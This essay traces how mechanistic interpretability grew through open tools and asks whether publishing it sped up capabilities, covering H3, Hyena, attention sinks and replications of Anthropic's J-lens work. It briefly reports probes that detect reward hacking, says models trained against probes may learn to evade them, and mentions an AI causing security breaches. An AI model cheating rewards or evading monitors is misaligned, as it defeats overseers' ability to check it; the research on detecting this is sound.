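
This history starts with the circuits articles on image models, which ran in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives an example from such models, in which the part that detects cars responds to wheel detectors firing underneath. Chris Olah, who had pursued this work at Google and OpenAI, left with Amodei to start Anthropic, where the team turned to language models. In December 2021 the team published a mathematical framework, exercises and some informal video talks in its Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers and notes. This first step, from images to language, is weak evidence for open publication, because some of the same people did both.

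The same release described Garçon, Anthropic's in-house tool for reading and editing a model's activations, even in models too large for one computer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained its design in *Garcon* but didn't release the code. The code was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's other software. The researchers invited people at other laboratories who wanted to build something similar to get in touch.

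Neel Nanda then left Anthropic, tried to do research on his own, and got "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He wrote TransformerLens, a free library whose core features closely follow Garçon's interface, and published it in 2022. When he appeared on the podcast AXRP in February 2023, he was working independently and producing teaching material for the field.

Anthropic had published the design, but the person who turned it into public software had already worked with the original at Anthropic. Without his library, newcomers could still have used baukit, a similar library that David Bau released the same year. Any single release therefore has less effect than a general habit of releasing tools.

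### What a newcomer could do afterwards

Suppose a student in 2021 wanted to try the test described earlier, in which a researcher copies Tokyo's continent into a sentence about Paris. The usual method was a hook, a small function that runs whenever the computation reaches the part of the model it is attached to. The student would have had to find the right part, write one hook to save the numbers during the Tokyo sentence and another to insert them during the Paris sentence, then remove both. Model families also name and arrange their parts differently, as *nnterp* (2025) explains, so code written for one family often needed changes to work on another.

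With TransformerLens, one command loads a model and a second runs it, returning its output and internal activations. The student can then write a function that changes some of those activations, pass it to the library, and run the model again. A small model fits in a browser notebook, so none of this requires a laboratory's computers. Callum McDougall's tutorials for ARENA, a training programme, teach the library through exercises with solutions, including one on induction heads. Nanda added a list of 200 open problems for people who had finished the exercises. Connor Kissane used the library to partially replicate Anthropic's induction heads paper.

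Studying very large models takes substantial hardware and engineering as well as convenient software. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them requires at least eleven of the 80-gigabyte graphics cards that well-equipped groups use. The researcher must also split the model across those cards and adapt the experiment to run on the split model.

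NNsight, a library from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, lets a student write an experiment on a laptop and run it remotely by adding one setting. The library sends the instructions to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps the model loaded, runs the experiment inside it, and returns only the numbers the student asked to save. Many users can safely share one copy of the model, which spreads the cost. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, using NDIF was faster than loading and running the model on a computing cluster for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

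By April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers that had used it. *eDIF* (2025) describes how researchers in Europe, which had no equivalent service, set out to build a compatible one on top of NNsight. They could plan it around existing public code, which was not possible with Garçon.

### Releases that built on each other

By 2025 researchers were building new tools from older ones. In March of that year, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the code and four terabytes of data from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced public code for a method that graphs some of the steps between a model's input and its output. For instance, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first activates a feature for Texas and then one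 for Austin. Anthropic had developed the method on its own models, but the public code runs on open-weight ones, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version.

Other groups soon extended it. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced that the circuit-tracing code could use NNsight, which meant that, with some preparation, it could run on any model in the most widely used public library. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), a post from that April, lists further additions. OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, had extended the graphs to cover attention, which the original left out. The code also supported components that researchers at Meta had trained. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, had applied a technique from systems biology to the graphs. Zach Goldfine, who was still taking the ARENA course, had built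 a tool for replicating interpretability papers and used it to draft a replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper.

Kenney and Goldfine are better evidence for open publication than the larger groups. A trusted network might well have included a few people at Meta, but it could hardly have included a physical scientist and a student whom nobody in the field had heard of. However, their projects are small and recent, and may produce nothing useful.

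Google has also released a successor to Gemma Scope, the autoencoder collection used in *SLAM*, and Neuronpedia began hosting the successor in January 2026. In a paper accepted at the INTERPLAY workshop, Friedman and colleagues used autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 to study how the model changes when developers extend it to handle images. In July 2026, Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's global workspace paper.

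### How fast the field grew

Counts of the field's size depend on what they include. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers at just three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as at the start of the period it covers, and projects that the annual number could reach 300 to 500 by 2027. Some of this growth probably reflects a change in terminology, since a team that would have written about "analysing representations" in 2019 may now call the same work mechanistic interpretability.

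AI research as a whole also grew. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is about 26 per cent growth a year. At that rate a field grows by 58 per cent in two years, while the Scopus count for interpretability rose almost eightfold. Large multiples are easier to reach from a small base, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the general growth in AI papers.

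Meetings grew too. The field's first academic workshop was at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2024. Its announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy. The second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. The number of workshops is a poor measure of growth, because organisers compete for places. ICML received about 150 workshop proposals on all subjects for 2025, and accepted 44 of the 247 it received for 2026. In 2025 Amodei mentioned reports that ICML had rejected a popular interpretability workshop for reasons that seemed like a pretext.

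Download figures are even weaker evidence of how many researchers use a tool. TorchLens, a package for extracting activations that is unrelated to TransformerLens, had 94,989 downloads by July 2026, according to pepy.tech's *torchlens* page. That total includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the package each time they test code, so it could represent many researchers or very few.

Author affiliations also give some evidence of where interpretability researchers work. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, of whom five listed Anthropic or Google DeepMind and nine listed a university. The other fifteen worked at non-profits, start-ups and small research groups, including six at Apollo Research, which organised the review. Apollo chose whom to invite, so the list is not a representative sample. But such a list would be hard to assemble if the field depended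 on the engineering of two or three large companies.

### Separating openness from everything else

These figures show that interpretability grew quickly while its tools were public, but not that public tools caused the growth. Language models became far more important over the same period, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* attributes the field's rise to that. On this account, the pressure to understand models grows as they become more consequential.

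The field also gained money and jobs. By 2025 several large AI companies had interpretability teams, and Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups as well as expanding its own work. Goodfire announced new venture funding in February 2026, a few months after starting a fellowship for interpretability researchers. Mentoring programmes brought in people. A participant in the summer 2024 programme run by MATS, which pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, co-founded Decode Research, a non-profit that builds interpretability tools. Decode Research then worked on the circuit-tracing release with participants in Anthropic's own fellowship. That release depended on a laboratory's findings, two mentoring programmes and open-weight models, so it makes little sense to credit the published code alone for whatever followed.

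The effect of mentoring is hard to separate from the effect of TransformerLens too. The library's gallery lists eight early research projects that used it, and Nanda was an author of five. His co-authors had both a good tool and an experienced supervisor. The other three projects are clearer evidence that the tool was useful by itself.

By 2026, help from AI models was another explanation for new arrivals to the field. Lin and colleagues wrote that, with these models, starting interpretability research or building a tool for it often cost "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Students who can ask a model to write the hooks have less need for a library that handles them.

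One possible test is to compare later work on findings released with code and findings released without it. The nearest existing evidence is about citations. *Position* (2026), which argues for making machine learning results easier to verify, reports that papers with official code at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 had on average more than twice as many citations as papers without. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found that the most cited 1 per cent of NeurIPS papers consistently came with code. Neither comparison shows that releasing code leads to more citations, as *Position* acknowledges for its own. Well-funded teams with strong results may be more likely to have time to tidy up their code, and more willing to do so when they expect readers.

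Studies that try to correct for such differences find a smaller effect. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that Goyal and colleagues compared similar papers and estimated an advantage of about 20 per cent after a team created a public code repository. The two estimates cover different papers, but the difference between 20 per cent and more than 100 per cent suggests that much of the raw gap comes from differences between teams that release code and teams that don't.

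Adjustment can also work in the other direction. In *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026), papers that shared code had a median of 3 citations, compared with 5 for papers that didn't, because they were newer. After adjustment for age and other differences, sharing code was associated with more citations. Papers with more grants were also more likely to share, and the number of grants and openness separately predicted citations. An interpretability study could adjust for funding in the same way, along with the authors' laboratory and whether they had an established mentor.

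Citations are a weak measure of follow-up work, since many papers cite a method without using it. *Position* also counted public repositories whose developers acknowledged building on someone else's. Their number stayed roughly level over three years, even though the share of accepted papers with code fell. For interpretability, counting papers that rerun, extend or contradict a finding would be more informative.

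The history of TransformerLens offers a better comparison, because the library began supporting different models at different times. Before version 3, developers had to rebuild each type of model inside the library, and Larson (2026) admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support "lagged behind the field". Version 3, released in April 2026, wraps the original models instead and supports 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2. Many models whose weights had long been public therefore became much easier to study that month.

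A researcher could count interpretability papers on those models before and after April 2026, and do the same for models that the library already supported. Suppose papers on the newly supported models rise from 10 to 30 a year, while papers on the others rise from 10 to 20. General growth in funding, hiring and interest would account for about 10 of the 20 additional papers on the newly supported models, and the remaining 10 would be the estimated effect of the tool. The estimate could be too high, because maintainers tend to add models that people are already asking for. It could also be too low if researchers could already use other libraries with those models.

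Open weights alone don't seem to be enough. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most of the recent papers they surveyed studied weak models even after much better ones were available to download, and they suspected that engineering was part of the reason. Researchers may also have chosen small models because they are cheaper and because many questions about basic mechanisms don't require a large one.

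### Growth around one method

If shared tools do attract researchers, they also influence what those researchers study. Gemma Scope supplies ready-made autoencoders and Neuronpedia displays their features, so a student can begin a project on sparse autoencoders in an afternoon, while a project using a less popular method may start with months of programming. If autoencoders turn out to be a poor way to understand models, public tools will have drawn many people into the same mistake. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) describes how researchers were still arguing in 2026 over whether autoencoders steer models better than much simpler methods do.

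TransformerLens may also have narrowed the field, because its users had a reason to keep studying old models until it supported new ones.

But closed groups can also concentrate on one method. Anthropic's researchers used Garçon for essentially all their interpretability work within the company, and Amodei says they adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons were so hard to interpret. Others reached the same method in parallel, so the enthusiasm for autoencoders may have come before the tools.

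Open release also makes a popular method easier to test, as it did for Chaudhary and Geiger. In 2026 the maintainers of SAELens, a public library for training autoencoders, added a benchmark of about 16,000 artificial features so users can check what an autoencoder finds against a known answer. Neuronpedia has also moved beyond autoencoder features. In June 2026 it announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads, the individual units of the attention mechanism, across 37 models.

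The number of papers can rise while progress stays slow. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. In the relative-speed calculation, new researchers shorten the wait for useful interpretability only if their results are sound and address problems that matter for safety. Twenty more papers on a method that doesn't work would enlarge the field but leave Ts about the same.

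## Whether published interpretability has sped up capabilities research

Published interpretability work has sped up capabilities research only if it contributed to an advance that researchers wouldn't soon have made without it. The developers who benefited must also have needed the publication, since a large laboratory may make the same finding privately. The best-known possible example starts with induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

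### How a model continues a pattern

Suppose a text contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" and, later, the words "The cat". An induction head raises the probability that "sat" comes next. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that this mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds the identity of the previous token to each token's activations, so the activations at "sat" include the fact that "cat" came just before. The induction head, in a later layer, matches the current token, "cat", against this information, attends to "sat", and copies it into the prediction.

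The procedure also works on sequences that never appeared in training, including random ones. Anthropic's researchers therefore argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern or task from its input without changing its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test of this on artificial sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to random guessing. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

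Researchers are still learning how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified model, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. People who train models may eventually find a use for that result. A mostly Stanford team had already found a use for induction heads by the end of 2022.

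### H3

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a state of fixed size and updating it at each token:

x(i) = A·x(i−1) + B·u(i)

y(i) = C·x(i) + D·u(i)

Here u(i) is the input at token i, x(i) is the state, y(i) is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the input's length. But in 2022 these models were still worse at predicting text than transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models.

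Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause with two small tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction test, a random sequence contains a special marker followed by a letter. The marker appears again at the end, and the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2". The table gives the percentage accuracy of small two-layer models.

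| Design | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

From the failures of the two older state space designs, Gated State Spaces and S4D, Fu and colleagues concluded that such models couldn't reliably store the token that follows a particular event, or compare tokens far apart. They built the H3 layer to do both:

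output = Q × long(short(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the input, and × multiplies them entry by entry. "Short" is a state space model whose matrix A moves every entry of the state down one place, so the state holds the last few tokens. "Long" is another state space model, which can hold information for the rest of the sequence. For the pair "a 3", multiplying by V stores "3" in "Long" only if the previous token was "a", and multiplying by Q retrieves it only when the current token is "a".

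The layer also improved the prediction of ordinary text. Fu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, against 24.0 for the better of the two older state space designs and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers out of twelve scored 19.6. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 5.4, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

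### Hyena

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) set out to replace attention entirely. They described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and added harder versions with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, as well as tasks such as counting and arithmetic. They used the tests to choose which properties of attention a replacement should keep, including the ability of any token to draw on any earlier token.

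The Hyena layer alternates two operations. A long convolution combines information from across the whole input using learned weights that are the same for every input. An entry-by-entry multiplication then makes the weighting depend on the input. H3 is a special case with two rounds of these operations.

On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena was 97.2 per cent accurate, while no other design that could run at that length exceeded 2.3 per cent. On ordinary text, a 355-million-parameter Hyena model almost matched a transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and needed about 20 per cent less computation to train. The Hyena layer was 100 times as fast as optimised attention on inputs of 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on short inputs and overtook attention somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. All the language models compared had fewer than a billion parameters.

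### How much the designs owed to interpretability

Research on induction heads led, at least in part, to H3. The induction test exposed a weakness, and Fu and colleagues designed the layer to remove it. But they took the multiplications from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires, and they credit the recall test to a 2016 paper on neural networks with fast-changing weights. The gain in speed came from the mathematics of state space models and from new software for running them on graphics cards, neither of which depended on interpretability.

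The H3 paper's results also suggest that part of the advance was already possible with existing layers. The paper tested a hybrid that combined two attention layers with the older Gated State Spaces layer, which had almost completely failed the induction test. This hybrid's perplexity was 19.8, which was 0.2 higher (worse) than the H3 hybrid's and 0.8 lower than the transformer's. The two attention layers could presumably do the recall that the rest of the model couldn't. Interpretability therefore seems to have helped the attention-free version of H3 a good deal, but to have helped the hybrid, the version that matched or beat transformers, very little.

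Publication mattered to the H3 team because they had no access to Anthropic's internal research. Without the paper, they would still have had the 2016 recall test, but the older designs scored 78 and 86 per cent on it, so those designs' weakness would have been easier to miss. If Anthropic had kept the finding private, it could still have used it to design new models without anyone outside the company knowing.

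Hyena's 20 per cent saving allows a rough estimate of how much interpretability research could have sped up capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A 20 per cent saving is then worth about 2.6 months of ordinary progress. If interpretability accounts for a third of that, its share is about 26 days. In the relative-speed calculation, with a dangerous capability five years away, this makes b about 1.4 per cent. With interpretability eight years away, publishing would break even if it sped up interpretability by 0.9 per cent. These numbers assume that leading developers adopted Hyena and got the same saving in far larger models. The saving would probably have been smaller on inputs of the same length, because attention accounts for a smaller share of the computation as models get wider.

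### What people expected in 2023, and what followed

AI safety researchers debated H3 online in 2023, and concern about it was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post on publishing. Some saw it as the first real example of a previously theoretical danger. Others were unimpressed. One participant knew of earlier papers that credited interpretability with an advance, but thought none of those advances had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. The participant cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computation tend to beat designs that rely on human insight.

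The same participant didn't think this settled whether to publish, since one lasting success could outweigh many failures. It also doesn't settle the question if interpretability research becomes more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety.

Another participant pointed out that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in safety. This critic thought that papers using interpretability to make models more capable were better and more numerous than those using it to make models safer. They blamed broad, exploratory work and wanted researchers to concentrate on models' values. A defender replied that the exploratory work aimed at a deep understanding of models, so it was unfair to judge it by how many safety methods it had produced so far.

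The tests used to design H3 and Hyena were too easy. In December 2023 Simran Arora, Michael Poli and colleagues traced 82 per cent of the remaining gap between attention and designs like these to differences in how well they recall earlier text. Real text requires a model to recall information many times at different points, whereas the original test required it only once, at the end.

Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard design for large language models, but both had successors. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu released Mamba, which builds on the H3 layer and lets the input control what the state keeps and discards. Gu and Dao motivated this change partly with an induction test. By the end of 2025, Nvidia and IBM had released language models that combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Hyena's main successors are in biology. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter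 DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, combines Hyena-style convolutions with attention and can process a million letters at a time.

The 2023 claim that nothing of this kind survives in larger models is therefore too strong. But hybrids might well have been developed without the research on induction heads. The Gated State Spaces hybrid beat a transformer in 2022, and RWKV, a design without attention, dates from 2021. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so it is unknown whether those models use any descendant of H3.

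### Attention sinks

An attention head gives each earlier token a score s and converts the scores into weights:

weight(i) = exp(s(i)) / sum of exp(s(j)) over all tokens j

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads therefore put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks and used them to explain why a model's output collapses when a developer discards the oldest tokens in a long conversation to save memory. They found that keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent ones prevented the collapse, and ran models on up to 4 million tokens of text.

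A change to the architecture deals with the cause by adding a term, exp(b), to the sum in the formula, so that the weights can add up to less than 1. Suppose a head gives four tokens a score of 0 each. Under the ordinary formula, each gets a weight of 25 per cent. With b set to 3, each gets about 4 per cent, and the head contributes very little. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, learn a value of b for each head.

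OpenAI's description of those models compares the change to the published work on sinks but doesn't say that the work led to it. There was also another route to the change. Two months before Xiao and colleagues' paper, Evan Miller, a software engineer, had publicly proposed adding a constant to the formula to get rid of the extreme activation values that make models hard to compress. And in 2025 Alibaba's researchers compared more than 30 variants of attention and found by trial and error that a learned gate on attention's output improved their models. The gate also removed most of the sinks, and the study of sinks helped to explain the improvement.

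Publication probably saved large laboratories little time in this case, because anyone with a model's weights can display its attention and see the pattern. It helped small teams more, because it gave them both the explanation and working code.

### Checking Potts's list

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, thinks it is unfair to say that the field has produced no improvements. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a 2025 meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. Besides H3 and attention sinks, he lists several other cases, and the evidence for them varies.

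The clearest example is from 2013. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show which patterns in an image activate a given part of a network, and applied it to AlexNet, which had won the leading image-recognition contest the year before. The pictures revealed flaws in the first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the distance between the places where the network applies them. The new network made fewer errors. The analysis almost certainly prompted the change, though people adjusting filter sizes by trial and error would probably have found it before long.

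Register tokens also came directly from analyzing models. In 2023, researchers at Meta and Inria, a French institute, noticed that image models were storing information about the whole picture in dull patches of background. They added a few blank tokens to hold that information instead. This removed the clutter that the stored information had caused in the models' internal maps, and modestly improved performance on tasks such as locating objects.

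Potts also credits better steering to causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a simple explanation matches a model's internal computation. Better steering gives developers more control over a model without necessarily making it more capable. Some published findings about model internals make safety training easier to undo, but that is a separate harm from speeding up capabilities research.

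Potts's weakest example is positional encoding, which tells a transformer each token's position in the text. He argues that careful study of transformers exposed the limits of early methods and led to better ones, which made today's very long inputs possible. But the most widely used replacement, rotary encoding, came mainly from a mathematical requirement that attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Potts calls this work interpretability "in a broad sense", but nearly any careful research on models would fit a definition that broad.

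Potts's list shows that analysis sometimes leads to improvement, but not how often, because he doesn't count the analyses that led nowhere. The list is also awkward to cite in defence of publication, since he wrote that he still had no comparable success story for safety.

### Training on internal features

Induction heads and attention sinks gave people ideas for new model designs. A more direct use of interpretability is to train a model using its activations. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from a human judgement, an automatic test or another model, but it can also come from a probe that reads the model's activations.

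Goodfire does this kind of work commercially. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast interview with two of its staff, describe the goal as "intentional model design", in which experts give a model goals and constraints directly instead of relying only on reward signals. In February 2026 the company published an experiment in which it trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, using rewards from probes that detect likely false statements. The trained model made roughly half as many of these statements as the original.

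The causal link is much clearer here than for H3, because the probe is part of the training method. It is less clear that the result counts as a capability gain, because a model that makes fewer false statements is both safer and easier to sell. Developers can also reduce false statements in other ways, such as paying for a second model to check every claim, so the probe's main benefit may be lower cost. A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade it, which is also a problem with published tests for deception.

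Goodfire's later work has concentrated on finding problems. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), probes detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A developer could use such probes to discard cheating attempts during training. That might well produce a more useful model, but detecting the cheating doesn't by itself show that it would. In another project, which Ai2 described in September 2026, Goodfire used the non-profit's openly released training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the broader improvements from training.

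Large laboratories could do all of this without Goodfire's papers, because they have their own interpretability teams and hold the weights, training data and intermediate versions of their own models. Publication matters more to smaller developers who train open-weight models. The public record is a poor guide to how much interpretability has helped capabilities overall, because a laboratory that gained an advantage this way would have good reason not to disclose it.

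### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on 16 November that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than four times as much. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

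Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), but the two companies will still work together. On the day the talks became public, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work.

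The talks show that a leading developer expected interpretability to be worth a great deal, but not that it had already made any model more capable. The reported timing suggests that OpenAI wanted help explaining dangerous failures, which a company has commercial reasons to prevent even if doing so adds no new capabilities. Part of the price would also have been for scarce staff. Debugging is harder to classify, because a tool that explains why a training run went wrong can save computation as well as prevent harm.

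OpenAI could already read everything Goodfire had published, and it had its own interpretability researchers. It was still willing to consider paying billions, which suggests that much of what it wanted was in Goodfire's people and private tools. A rule against publishing papers would not have affected either.

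## Testing findings from closed models on open ones

By late 2026, researchers had tested two of Anthropic's findings about Claude on open-weight models. The main claims of the global workspace paper held up, though some of its most striking details did not. Tests of the other finding, that Claude can sometimes detect a change to its own activations, gave conflicting results.

### How the J-lens works

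The workspace paper relies on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into a list of words. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the activations from any layer by W, the matrix that normally scores tokens after the last layer. This works poorly in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction than in the last layer.

The J-lens corrects for that difference using a Jacobian, which is a table of ratios. Suppose raising one activation in a middle layer by 0.01 raises one in the last layer by 0.02, a ratio of 2. The Jacobian contains this ratio, in the limit of very small changes, for every pair of middle-layer and last-layer activations. Gemma 2 9B represents each token with 3,584 activations per layer, so its Jacobian at each layer contains almost 13 million ratios.

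The ratios vary from one text to another, because they partly reflect what the model is doing with a concept in a particular sentence. To find what holds in general, the researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averaged them over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the list of activations at layer l and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. Including later tokens lets the method find words that the model might write soon, as well as the one it is about to write. To read a new activation h, a researcher computes

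scores = W · norm(J(l) · h)

where norm rescales the list, and looks at the words with the highest scores. If J(l) leaves the activations unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

In Anthropic's example, Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the readout from Claude's middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction, so researchers could replace "spider" with "ant", which changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

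The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations. The boldest claim about it, called selectivity, is that Claude needs the J-space for deliberate reasoning but not for automatic tasks. When the researchers removed its most active contents, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but Claude still wrote fluently. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

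### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic released its code, the prompts from its experiments, and interactive readouts from Claude for selected examples. Outsiders who want to try the lens on new prompts have to build one for another model.

Most of the computation goes into backward passes, which trace a number in the last layer back to the activations that influenced it. Each prompt needs one pass for every entry in the model's list. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, 1,000 prompts would take about 3.6 million passes and 25 prompts about 90,000. In Anthropic's tests on Claude, even ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens.

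Nanda and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B. They also built a lens from four prompts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight graphics cards, though they checked that one less carefully. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports these results for the 27-billion-parameter model:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
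|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Finding distinct stages among the layers | Similar stages, less clearly separated |
| Multilingual prompts | Held |
| Prompts with typos | Held |
| Word association | Low scores, but Nanda counted it as a success |
| Multi-step recall | Ambiguous |
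| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counted word association as a success because the test accepted only one answer per question and other relevant words ranked high in the readout. The failures are harder to interpret. Anthropic had found that Claude picks a rhyme before writing the line, and that the steps of a sum appear in the right order in successive layers. Nanda thought these were among the most convincing results in the paper, but his team could reproduce neither in Qwen. He suspected that his team had made a mistake or that Qwen was weaker than Claude.

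The recall result is ambiguous. If a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first computing "France" and then retrieving its capital, replacing "France" in the middle layers should change the answer. But the directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap. If they do, editing the country also edits the answer directly, and the experiment would appear to work even if the model never took the intermediate step.

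Researchers can separate the two explanations by also swapping the answer. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital, which suggests that Claude had not yet computed the capital. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well. Nanda thought the questions were too easy, since the team had to write new ones that Qwen could answer. The Qwen result therefore neither supports nor contradicts Anthropic's explanation.

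The team, working outside Anthropic, also used the method to find a possible internal process that the original paper did not describe. On ambiguous sentences, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readout. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The evidence is preliminary, with only two hand-picked prompts for each kind of wordplay.

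### Smaller models

*JLence*, a reimplementation on GitHub, has no apparent connection to Anthropic. Its developer worked from another person's description of the method, wrote new code and ran it on a single Mac. The developer tested two Qwen 2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reports reproducing five of six headline findings.

That count is generous. One of the five checks that the software computes the lens correctly. Another, which the developer calls anecdotal, compares models' answers to questions such as "Who are you?" with their internal readouts.

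The other three are more informative. When Gemma 2 9B had to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens readout by layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind. The logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until six layers later. The developer also found that the layers fall into stages similar to those in Claude, and repeated Anthropic's France-to-China edit, which again changed all four answers.

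But the developer also applied the same edit to questions about Germany, where it should have had no effect. It had almost none in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in Gemma 2 9B it raised the probability of answering "Beijing" for Germany's capital to 72 per cent. The edit seems to have replaced something closer to "European country" than "France", so the four changed answers are weaker evidence of a shared representation of France than they first appear.

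The sixth finding, selectivity, did not replicate. Removing part of Gemma's J-space reduced its multi-step reasoning by 36 per cent, but removing a random part of the same size reduced it by 32 per cent. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed both the model's answer about the language and the language of the continuation.

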